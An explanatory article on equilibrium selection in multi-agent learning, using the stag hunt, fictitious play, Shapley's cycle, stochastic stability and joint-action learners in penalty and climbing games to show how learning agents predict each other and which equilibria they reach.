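# Equilibrium selection and predicting other agents' policies in multi-agent learning

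## Games with several equilibria, and why each agent must guess what the others will do

Multi-agent learning studies how several decision-makers, usually computer programs, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They might be robots in a warehouse, automated traders in a market or players in a team game. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so each needs some expectation of their behavior. Many of these situations have several stable outcomes, or equilibria, and the agents' expectations help determine which one the group reaches. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

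In its simplest form, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation, and a mixed policy gives probabilities over actions instead. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), a survey of the theory, gives two readings of a mixed policy. The player may actually choose at random, or the probabilities may describe what someone else believes about a player who will simply pick an action. Under the second reading, a mixed policy is the same mathematical object as a conjecture, which is an agent's prediction of what another agent will do.

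A best response is a policy that earns a player the most, given the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions, but his theorem does not determine how many more a game has.

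### The stag hunt

Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* describes a deer hunt in which each hunter must stay at his post, and a hare runs past. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) assigned payoffs to the hunters' choices. Two hunters choose at the same time between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each earns 4. A hunter who chooses stag alone earns 0, and a hunter who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does.

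| Payoff to one hunter | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Suppose a hunter believes her partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then earns her 4p on average and hunting hare earns her 3, so she should hunt stag only if p is at least 0.75. At exactly 0.75 she is indifferent, which produces a third equilibrium in which both hunt stag with probability 0.75 and each earns 3 on average. This equilibrium is unstable because if one hunter becomes even slightly more likely to hunt stag, the other's only best response is to hunt stag too, and if she becomes slightly less likely, it is to hunt hare.

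The threshold also follows from how much a hunter loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. The loss is 1 from joint stag hunting and 3 from joint hare hunting, so the threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The lone stag hunter's payoff of 0 therefore affects the threshold, although nobody receives it in either pure equilibrium. In the version in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), a hare is worth 3 if the partner hunts stag but only 2 if both hunt hares, and the threshold drops to two thirds. In an example from *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), the lone stag hunter's payoff is −10, and the threshold is about 0.92.

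John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who wrote the standard theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, compared equilibria in two ways. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium, and gives some player more. In this game, it is the equilibrium where both players choose stag. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players choose the action that is best if the opponent is equally likely to take either action. Here both players choose hare in the risk-dominant equilibrium, because at p = 0.5 stag earns 2 and hare earns 3.

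*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a reason for using even odds as the test. An outside observer doesn't know what value of p each hunter has in mind, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A hunter goes for the stag only if her p is above 0.75, so the observer expects each to choose stag with probability 0.25. If the hunters themselves are given this forecast, each expects 4 × 0.25 = 1 from stag and 3 from hare, so both choose hare.

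Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless ranked payoff dominance first, assuming that rational players can rely on each other's collective rationality. Van Damme finds their arguments not fully convincing, and Harsanyi himself switched to risk dominance in 1995. The switch makes good intuitive sense. Van Damme and Carlsson imagine a bet that pays you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if that person declines. The equilibrium in which both accept is better, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90% sure the other person will accept. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over, and add that laboratory subjects often fail to coordinate on the best equilibrium too.

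### What a list of equilibria leaves out

Even if both hunters know the whole table and can compute all three equilibria, that knowledge alone gives neither a reason to choose stag over hare or hare over stag. Each should hunt stag if she is at least 75% sure that the other will, but the other's choice depends on the same guess about her. This reasoning is as consistent with both hunting hare as with both hunting stag.

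Nash's argument for equilibrium assumes that a rational theory of play makes a unique prediction and that the players know it. Knowing the prediction must not lead any player to depart from it, so it has to be an equilibrium. Van Damme points out that this argument works only if the theory selects one equilibrium in every game. The usual stricter definitions of equilibrium don't rule out either pure equilibrium in the stag hunt, because a hunter who deviates alone from either one is strictly worse off, and equilibria with that property meet all of those definitions.

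An equilibrium is a combination of policies, so an agent can't play one by itself. If two agents play their parts of different equilibria, the result is usually not an equilibrium. For example, a hunter who chooses stag and a partner who chooses hare earn 0 and 3. Coordination is harder when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In Chicken, another game from the textbook, two drivers on a collision course either stay on course or swerve. If one stays and the other swerves, they earn 7 and 2, and if both stay, they earn 0. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, so payoff dominance can't select between them, and if both drivers play their part of the equilibrium they prefer, they crash. Even when players don't disagree, the payoffs may give them no reason to choose one equilibrium over another, as when two players earn 10 for choosing the same label,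 A or B, and 0 otherwise.

Players settle such cases by relying on something outside the payoff table, such as habit, shared history or a feature that everyone notices. When experimenters paid people to name the same English city as an anonymous partner, most wrote London. Talking beforehand helps less than one might expect. In the textbook's stag hunt, a hare hunter earns more when the partner hunts stag, so someone who intends to hunt hare still has a reason to announce "stag", and the announcement doesn't prove that they will hunt stag. Van Damme cites the game theorist Robert Aumann for the conclusion that talk can't create trust where there was none.

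### Learning, and where it ends up

An agent that can't deduce what its partner will do may be able to find out by playing. In a repeated game, the players play the same game many times, and their policies can depend on the history. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, is the best-known example of such a policy. Repetition gives an agent evidence, but it also adds equilibria. The folk theorems show, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what the others cannot prevent it from earning. In the stag hunt, that minimum is 3. Two hunters could therefore hunt stag on even days and hare on odd days, for an average of 3.5, and neither would gain by breaking the pattern.

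A stochastic game adds a state that changes, such as the positions of robots on a warehouse floor. At each step the agents see the state and act, each collects a reward, and the next state depends on what they all did and possibly on chance. A stochastic game with only one state is a repeated game, and one with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

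Q-learning is the simplest widely used method. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total reward it expects after taking action a in state s and acting as well as it can from then on. When it receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the step size, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. An independent learner runs this update on its own actions and treats everyone else as part of the environment, so its table doesn't represent the partner explicitly. The values still reflect an implicit guess about what the partner will do. In the stag hunt with γ = 0, the entry for stag stays near four times the recent share of the agent's stag hunts that the partner joined,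 and it exceeds the entry for hare when that share is above 0.75. Early in training both agents act more or less at random, so the entry for stag is about 2. Albrecht and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop, in which each agent's drift toward hare further lowers the other's value for stag.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities with which two agents hunt stag. Agent 1's expected reward is 4θ₁θ₂ + 3(1 − θ₁), and its slope in θ₁ is 4θ₂ − 3. The update therefore raises θ₁ when θ₂ is above 0.75 and lowers it when θ₂ is below 0.75. This is the same threshold we get for a hunter who acts on beliefs about the other, even though the algorithm has no explicit beliefs.

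The starting point now decides which equilibrium the agents reach. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium. If both agents take small, exact gradient steps, the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.5 separates the two basins, because the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ shrinks while the distance of their sum from 1.5 grows. Pairs that start above the line, which are one eighth of all starting pairs, end at stag, and the other seven eighths end at hare.

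*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) contains a similar map. Each agent best responds to its belief about its partner, then updates that belief based on what it sees. If both beliefs start above the threshold, the agents settle on stag. If both start below it, they settle on hare. If they start on opposite sides, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. In a symmetric game like this, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin. (A footnote in the paper reverses the condition. A threshold above one half makes the *safe* action risk-dominant.) Peysakhovich and Lerer then shift the threshold by changing the agents' preferences. If an agent weighs its partner's payoff equally with its own, the threshold in the game above falls from 0.75 to 0.375. In their two-player experiments, giving one agent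 such preferences helped almost as much as giving them to both, though it didn't guarantee the good outcome.

A run of random errors can carry a pair out of the hare basin, but errors carry pairs back more easily. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works out the long-run behaviour of log-linear learning, in which agents revise their actions with occasional errors that are rarer the more payoff they lose. As the noise shrinks, the probability of finding the pair at the equilibrium worth 3, instead of the one worth 4, reaches 0.99995. More data, larger networks or longer training make no difference, because the bias toward hare comes from the learning dynamics. Skyrms reports the same tendency in large populations with random encounters. As a partial exception, he reports that a group spends about half its time hunting stag if one central figure plays with everybody and revises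 his choice much less often than the rest.

Attitudes to risk can also affect which equilibrium agents reach. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents on a stag hunt played over many steps. The least risk-averse agents settled on stag, with team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse settled on hare, with returns near 20. When the partner started to act erratically, the stag hunters did much worse, while the hare hunters' returns barely changed. The game pays 4 for joint stag, 2 for hare and 0 for a lone stag hunter, so stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with probability above one half. The paper calls hare risk-dominant, but at a threshold of exactly one half neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other, so the agents' risk aversion probably determined which one they reached.

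Proving that a method converges usually doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach. Zhang, Shamma and Li (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most work in the field proves convergence to some equilibrium, even though equilibria can have drastically different payoffs. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, point out that for policy gradients, a convergence guarantee that holds near each stable equilibrium doesn't determine which one the agents get near.

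### A moving target, and three ways to misjudge it

Reinforcement learning for a single agent usually assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. That assumption fails when other agents are also learning. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same, because the other agents have updated their policies. This non-stationarity invalidates the usual convergence guarantees.

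In *The Coordination Gap* (2026), independent Q-learners played repeated games in which agents do well by taking turns to win, and they coordinated worse than agents acting at random. The paper's explanation is partly non-stationarity and partly that the reward for letting another agent win arrives many episodes later, too late for these learners to connect it with their actions. The comparison with random play can't separate the two causes.

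Nearly every method for learning in games runs the same loop. An agent observes what the others did, forms a conjecture about what they will do (explicitly, or inside its value estimates), and responds to it. The others observe that response and change their own conjectures. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one agent favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first then learns to play rock, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. In the stag hunt, the loop tends to converge, but often to the equilibrium with lower payoffs.

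An agent in this loop can be wrong about what the other agent is doing now, how the other would respond to an action the first has never taken, or how the other will learn. These errors can affect payoffs in similar ways, but they need different remedies.

The most common mistake is to misjudge the partner's current behaviour. If the partner hunts stag on 80% of days but the agent estimates 60%, the agent chooses hare and earns 3, when stag would have averaged 3.2. More observation corrects the estimate if the agent can see the partner's choices and the partner keeps the same policy.

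Watching more of the same play doesn't correct an agent's mistaken belief about how others would respond to actions it hasn't tried. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and both have hunted hare for a month. The agent predicts hare every morning and is right every time. But it has never seen how the partner responds to a stag hunt, which is to hunt stag the next day. Hunting stag would lower the agent's payoff by 3 on the first day and raise it by 1 on each day after that, so the agent would break even after three more days and then be ahead. If it never tries, it can go on believing that the partner always hunts hare, because nothing it sees will contradict that belief. Knowing the equilibrium may not help, because, as Albrecht and colleagues note, an equilibrium need not specify what agents do in situations that equilibrium play never reaches.

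Errors about learning are mistakes about how the partner's policy will change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) uses the term active non-stationarity for changes caused by an agent's own past decisions, and relates these to opponents who change strategy in response to those decisions. Formally, a learning rule is also a policy that depends on the history, so the distinction between misjudging a reaction and misjudging a learner is partly a matter of definition. In practice, one experiment can reveal a fixed reaction like tit-for-tat, whereas a learning rule may become apparent only over many rounds.

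A partner using fictitious play best responds to the frequencies of the agent's past actions. If it has seen the agent hunt stag on 5 days out of 10, it hunts hare. Ten more stag hunts in a row would bring the count to 15 out of 20, exactly the threshold, and an eleventh would make the partner switch to stag. The agent would lose 33 points over those 11 days and gain 1 a day afterwards, so it comes out ahead only if the two go on hunting together for more than 33 days after the switch. An agent that takes the partner's policy as fixed never tries this. One that expects the partner to switch within three days gives up after three, having lost 9 points, with the count at 8 out of 13.

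## Fictitious play: predicting others from the frequencies of their past actions

The simplest way to predict another agent is to count how often it has taken each action. George Brown of the RAND Corporation based a procedure called fictitious play on this idea, which he described in a 1949 report and a 1951 paper. He wanted to solve zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists later used it as a model of how players might learn from experience.

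### The counting rule

Each player keeps a weight w(a) for every action a that the other player can take. A round then has these steps:

1. Turn the weights into a conjecture by dividing each by their total: p(a) = w(a) / Σ w(b).
2. Choose the action x with the highest expected payoff, Σ p(a) u(x, a), where u(x, a) is the payoff from x when the other player takes a.
3. See what the other player did, and add 1 to the weight of that action.

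The initial weights represent what the player expects before seeing any actions. Starting at 3 and 1 is like having watched the other player take the first action three times and the second once.

Fictitious play models the other player as having a fixed mixed policy. It works well against such a player because the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities. But if both players use fictitious play, neither has a fixed policy because both are learning, so each player's model of the other is wrong.

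The rule also reacts more slowly as the rounds accumulate. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, writes the update as a weighted average. If there are no initial weights, the conjecture after round t + 1 is t/(t + 1) times the old conjecture plus 1/(t + 1) times the newest action. A hunter who has watched her partner hunt hare 1,000 times would need to see the partner hunt stag 3,000 times in a row before stag looked as good to her as hare.

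In the stag hunt, where hunting stag is worthwhile if the partner does so with probability of at least 0.75, the initial weights can determine which equilibrium the hunters reach. Suppose both hunters start with weights of 3.2 on stag and 1 on hare. Each puts the probability of stag at 3.2/4.2, or about 0.76, and hunts stag. The weights become 4.2 and 1, the probability rises to 0.81, and they hunt stag for ever. If they start with 2.8 and 1 instead, the probability is 0.74, so both hunt hare. It falls to 0.58 after one round, and they hunt hare for ever. The two starting weights on stag differ by only 0.4, less than half of what a single observation adds. If one hunter starts at 3.2 to 1 and the other at 2.8 to 1, the first hunts stag while the second hunts hare, they swap in the second round, and both hunt hare from the third round on.

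Once two players using fictitious play both play a strict equilibrium (one where anyone who deviates alone does strictly worse) in the same round, they never leave it. Each player's action was already best against the counts of the opponent's past actions, and it is also best against the opponent's latest action, so it stays best when the player adds that action to the counts.

### Frequencies can converge while play does not

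In one game, each player gets 1 if both choose the same action, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 starts with weights of 1 on A and 1.5 on B, and player 2 starts with 1.5 on A and 1 on B.

| Round | Player 1's weights on A and B | Player 1 plays | Player 2's weights on A and B | Player 2 plays | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | B | 1.5, 1 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1.5 | A | 1.5, 2 | B | 0 |
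| 3 | 2, 2.5 | B | 2.5, 2 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 2.5 | A | 2.5, 3 | B | 0 |

In every round, each player switches to the action the other has just played, and this continues forever. After 100 rounds, each has played A and B 50 times, and player 1 believes that player 2 will play A with probability 0.498. The frequencies are approaching the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player independently chooses A or B with equal probability. The two players never match, although they would match half the time if they played that equilibrium.

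The frequencies are accurate, but they leave out the order of the actions and which actions coincided. Player 1 expects to earn about 0.5 a round and earns nothing, but no step of the rule compares the two. Player 1 also never randomises. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) points out that conjectures can approach a mixed equilibrium while the best response to them is a single action in each round, not a mixture. Most convergence theorems for fictitious play are about the frequencies, so a proof that play "converges to equilibrium" in this sense does not guarantee that the players earn anything.

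The example depends on the half-weights, which prevent ties. If the counts start at zero and the players fail to match, they face a tie after every second round, and if they break ties at random, they soon match and stay matched. Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove that players who remember the whole history coordinate with probability one in pure coordination games where failing to match gives a payoff of zero. Players with limited memory may not coordinate. For example, if each player remembers only the last round, a pair that fails to match once will swap actions forever.

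Simultaneous updating also matters. Berger went back to the original papers and found that Brown had the players update in turn. In the matching game, player 1 would play B, player 2 would add that to its counts before choosing, and both would play B from the first round on. Updating in turn is fine for a computation, or for players who move in turn, but not for players who must choose at the same time.

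### Where it converges, and how slowly

Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. This is enough for Brown's purpose because a player can run the procedure offline and then randomise according to the resulting average policy, and no opponent can push its expected payoff much below the value of the game. All equilibria of such a game also give the same payoffs, so it makes little difference which one the procedure finds.

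The speed of convergence has been harder to establish. The usual measure is the total that the two players could gain by best responding to each other's average policy. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, so that halving it takes at most about four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found an exception, but it relied on breaking ties between best responses in the most harmful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, avoided ties with a ten-action game in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed a game for every whole number k from 2 upwards in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), so there is no slowest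 rate of this kind. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds in their game with 20 actions per player, and 256 times as many in the one with 76.

Fictitious play also converges in potential games, a large class of games where the players' interests are better aligned. In these games, a single function of everyone's actions changes by the amount a player gains or loses when that player alone changes action. In the stag hunt, this function can be 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they hunt different animals. A hunter who switches from stag to hare when the other hunts hare gains 3, and one who switches from hare to stag when the other hunts stag gains 1, which matches the changes in the function.

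Berger uses potential functions to give a short proof for the alternating version. A player switches only to an action that does better against the other's latest action, so (ties aside) every switch raises the potential. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so the switching has to stop, and it stops at a pure equilibrium. With simultaneous updating, each player's new action is better against the other's previous action, so the potential need not rise and the argument fails. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved that the frequencies still converge under simultaneous updating if the potential matches each player's gains up to a constant factor. The matching game meets that condition, so the frequencies converge even for the pair that never matches.

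Even when fictitious play reaches a good outcome, it may take far too long. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) built two-player games that have only one equilibrium and always give both players the same payoff. In these games, the number of rounds fictitious play needs to reach the equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of actions, however the players break ties.

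### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Shapley showed that the frequencies need not converge. His example in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* has two players with three actions each. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2's action. Player 2 earns 1 for choosing action 3 against action 1, action 1 against action 2, or action 2 against action 3. All other payoffs are 0.

Suppose both start with action 1. Player 1 has no reason to switch, but player 2 would rather play 3 against 1, and switches. Player 1 now earns nothing. Once it has seen player 2 play 3 more often than 1, it switches to 3 as well. Player 2 then wants to play 2, player 1 eventually follows, and play cycles through the pairs (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1) and back to (1,1).

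The runs keep getting longer because new rounds have to outweigh a longer history before a player switches actions. If the players start with empty counts and keep their current action when there is a tie, the first nine runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds. The ratio between one run and the next approaches 1.466, the solution of θ³ − θ² = 1, so each trip round the cycle eventually takes about 9.9 times as long as the last. Each round changes the frequencies less as the history grows, but the latest run's share of all rounds so far approaches about 32%, so the frequencies keep moving. They circle the game's only equilibrium, where each action has probability one third, and stay at least a fixed distance away.

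Cycling can leave the players better off. Exactly one of them earns 1 in each round of the cycle, so their combined payoff is 1 per round, compared with two thirds at the equilibrium. But their predictions are poor, because each player keeps expecting an action long after the other has stopped playing it.

Shapley proved that the cycle persists when the payoffs change but keep their order, and that it doesn't depend on how players break ties. He thought fictitious play fails only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. People seem to cycle in a similar but milder way. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs of subjects repeatedly played three-action games, including one where theory predicts that learning won't settle. Their play cycled strongly, but on average it was close to equilibrium. This may be because people give more weight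 to recent rounds. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008) show that when noisy learners do this in games like Shapley's, their average play often settles while their conjectures keep cycling, though the average need not be a Nash equilibrium.

Fictitious play can also fail to converge in games where both players do best by coordinating. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, imagine two lovers who can't communicate and must each choose one of seven pairs of horses on a merry-go-round. Each earns 6 if they choose the same pair. If they sit on opposite sides they earn 5 and 4, and if one sits just behind the other they earn 4 and 0. Riding together is a strict equilibrium at all seven positions. But from some starting histories the two chase each other round the circle, always on nearly opposite sides. In the sequence Foster and Young compute,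 the first stage of the chase lasts 8 rounds and the twentieth lasts 99,719.

### Adding noise

Foster and Young think the rule fails because it has too little randomness to escape from an unproductive pattern and gives too much weight to the distant past. They conjecture that a learning rule can coordinate reliably in every coordination game only if it has both random perturbations and some way of forgetting.

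Smoothed fictitious play supplies the randomness. Players count as before, but choose action x with probability

P(x) = exp(U(x)/τ) / Σ exp(U(y)/τ),

where U(x) is the expected payoff of x and τ sets the amount of noise. When τ is close to 0, this is almost a best response. In the matching game above, with τ = 0.1, the players have a 21% chance of matching in the first round, and if they do, both sets of counts then favour the same action.

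Fictitious play can fail to converge even with smoothing. Benaïm and Hirsch, in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, study players whose payoffs vary randomly from round to round, which has the same effect as smoothing. With two players and two actions each, the frequencies converge with probability one unless the game has uncountably many equilibria. But in a three-player game devised by James Jordan, the probability of convergence is zero for a range of parameter values. In that game, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1.

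In Peyton Young's model of adaptive play, from *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players also forget old rounds. Each player looks at a random sample of k of the last m rounds and best responds to the frequencies in it. If k is at most half of m, the players in a coordination game end up at one of the pure equilibria with probability one, because the random sampling eventually breaks up any cycle. Once the same equilibrium fills the whole memory, every sample is the same, so the players stay there.

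If each player makes a mistake with a small probability ε, no equilibrium is permanent any more, but some are harder to leave than others. In the stag hunt with samples of 10 from the last 20 rounds, suppose both players have been hunting stag. A hunter switches to hare when her sample has at least three hares, because 7 stags out of 10 is below the threshold of 0.75, so three mistakes by her partner are enough to start a shift to hare. If both have been hunting hare, she needs at least eight stags in her sample to switch to stag. If ε is 0.01, the chance that a hunter makes at least three mistakes in a given stretch of 20 rounds is about 1 in 1,000, while the chance of at least eight is about 1 in 90 billion.

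The chance of leaving stag therefore shrinks like ε³, and the chance of leaving hare like ε⁸. As mistakes become rarer, the ratio of time spent at hare to time spent at stag grows like 1/ε⁵, so in the limit the players spend almost all their time at hare. Young calls an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time spent there stays positive in this limit. In general, if stag is worthwhile when the other player chooses it with probability above q, leaving stag requires mistakes in a share 1 − q of the sample, and leaving hare requires them in a share q. Hare is harder to leave when q is above one half, which is also the condition for hare to be risk-dominant. In games with more than two actions, the stochastically stable equilibrium and the risk-dominant one can differ.

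*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) reaches the same conclusion for a finite population in which more successful actions spread and mutations take the place of mistakes. In a stag hunt among 100 hunters who all play one another, 25 simultaneous mutations are enough to switch the population from stag to hare, but switching it back takes 76.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that mistakes are about equally common at both equilibria. If players at hare experimented far more often, with probability ε^(1/4) instead of ε, the chance of leaving hare would shrink only like ε², and the process would select stag. The results also assume that everyone samples alike. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) studies large populations without mistakes and finds that no state of partial miscoordination is stable if all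 agents use the same sample size. When sample sizes differ, such states are often stable, and sometimes most of the pairs who meet fail to coordinate.

### How long the selection takes

A more common criticism is that it would take far too long to happen. If everyone in the population of 100 hunts stag and errs 1% of the time, the chance that 25 or more err in the same round is about 1 in 10²⁷. Kreindler and Young (2011) explain in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* that the wait grows exponentially with population size when noise is low. Over any realistic period, the starting point would determine the outcome, just as it does without noise.

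The economist Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that people often deal only with their neighbours. If the 100 hunters stand in a ring and each responds only to the two beside her, one neighbour hunting hare is enough to make hare the better choice. When two adjacent hunters choose hare by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to stay with it, and hare spreads by one hunter on each side every round. With a 1% error rate, some adjacent pair makes this mistake about once in 100 rounds, and the whole ring has switched about 50 rounds later. A bigger ring doesn't delay the switch near any given hunter, because hare spreads from many places at once.

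Kreindler and Young show that selection can be fast even when everybody interacts with everybody, as long as the noise is small but not tiny. With an error rate of about 5%, they estimate that it takes between 20 and 50 revisions per person. They describe the spreading action as an innovation that has a higher payoff than the status quo. But it spreads because it is risk dominant, and in the stag hunt risk dominance favours hare.

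Under the smoothed rule, this takes little noise. Suppose everyone in a very large population starts by hunting stag and responds each round to the previous round's shares, with τ set so that 5% err at first. The share hunting stag then falls from 95% to 91%, 87%, 81%, 67%, 27% and 0.4% in successive rounds. Each round's errors make stag a little less attractive in the next, so the decline doesn't require an unlikely coincidence. If 1% err at first, the share instead settles at about 98.7%, and only a rare run of mistakes could move the population away from stag.

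## Learning the value of joint actions

In fictitious play, the players already know the payoffs and only have to predict each other. Reinforcement learners usually have to learn the payoffs too. An independent learner credits each reward to its own action, while a joint-action learner credits it to the combination of everyone's actions and keeps separate beliefs about what the others will do. Claus and Boutilier (1998) drew this distinction in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* and compared the two kinds of learner in repeated games where all agents receive the same reward. Agents in such games always agree on which outcome is best, so conflicting interests can't be the reason they end up at a poor one.

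### What joint values add

A repeated game has only one state, so the Q-learning update becomes simpler:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]

For an independent learner, a is its own action, while for a joint-action learner, a is a joint action, such as "I chose A and my partner chose B". A joint-action learner therefore has to see what its partner did. With two agents and three actions each, an independent learner's table has three entries and a joint-action learner's has nine.

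A joint-action learner can't just pick the highest entry, because it controls only its own part of the joint action. It counts the others' past actions, as in fictitious play, and uses the resulting probabilities to weight the joint values:

EV(aᵢ) = Σ Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Π Pr(aⱼ)

The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions, and the product multiplies the probabilities of the actions aⱼ in that combination. The agent then chooses its own action as if these expected values were ordinary Q-values.

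In the first test, two agents each chose one of two actions, and earned 10 if their choices matched and 0 otherwise. They chose using the exponential formula from smoothed fictitious play, with noise that shrank over time. Over 100 trials, the joint-action learners were slightly more likely than the independent learners to match after a given number of rounds. The independent learners also coordinated quickly, and reached each of the two equilibria in about half the trials.

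The extra information helped so little because a joint-action learner loses most of it when it averages over its partner's actions before choosing its own. Suppose its partner has chosen A in 60% of rounds. The joint-action learner multiplies 0.6 by 10 and values A at 6. An independent learner has earned 10 in about 60% of the rounds in which it chose A, so its estimate is also about 6. Claus and Boutilier attribute the remaining advantage to the joint-action learners' values being further apart, which led the exploration rule to choose the better action slightly more often.

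The two estimates can differ. An independent learner averages only over rounds in which it took the action, so its values reflect any correlation between the agents' choices, whereas the formula above assumes there is none. For example, when two players using fictitious play keep swapping actions and never match, a joint-action learner would value each action at about half the prize, while an independent learner would value both at zero.

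However, a joint-action learner can revalue an action it isn't taking. If its partner switches to hunting stag while the learner is still hunting hare, the learner sees the change and raises its estimate for stag. An independent learner in the same position keeps receiving a payoff of 3 and learns nothing about stag until it happens to hunt one.

### The penalty game

Both kinds of learner have more trouble when failing to coordinate brings a penalty. In the penalty game, the agents share the reward shown, and k is zero or negative.

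| Shared reward | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | k | 0 | 10 |

The game has three pure equilibria: both agents play A, both play B, or both play C. An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to take each action values A and C at (10 + 0 + k)/3 each and B at 2/3, so it prefers B whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, it values A and C at −30 each. If it instead thought A was its partner's most likely action, and B and C were equally likely, it would have to be about 84% sure of A before choosing A itself.

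Early in training, both agents explore roughly at random, so uniform beliefs are accurate. An independent learner's average rewards produce the same ranking of actions. Each agent then avoids A and C, which gives the other even more reason to play B. Claus and Boutilier consider convergence to the equilibrium worth 2 almost certain when k is −100. With a milder penalty, a few lucky matches can make A or C look good enough to keep trying. In their experiments, the chance of reaching one of the two best equilibria rose as k approached 0.

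### The climbing game

In the penalty game, the agents go more or less straight to an equilibrium. The climbing game takes them there by a longer route.

| Shared reward | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If each agent expects the other to act at random, agent 1 values A, B and C at −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and agent 2 values them at −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore choose C and earn 5, although (C, C) isn't an equilibrium.

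Agent 2 could now raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B, but it would lose 30 whenever agent 1 tried A. If agent 1 experiments with A and B equally often, agent 2 prefers B only once it believes that agent 1 will choose C at least 92% of the time, so exploration has to decrease before agent 2 switches. After the switch, agent 1 can raise the reward from 6 to 7 by playing B as well. The agents then stay at 7, because neither can gain by changing its action alone. Agent 1 would prefer A only if it thought agent 2 would play A with probability above about 0.77 and B otherwise, and agent 2 has no reason to play A while agent 1 plays B.

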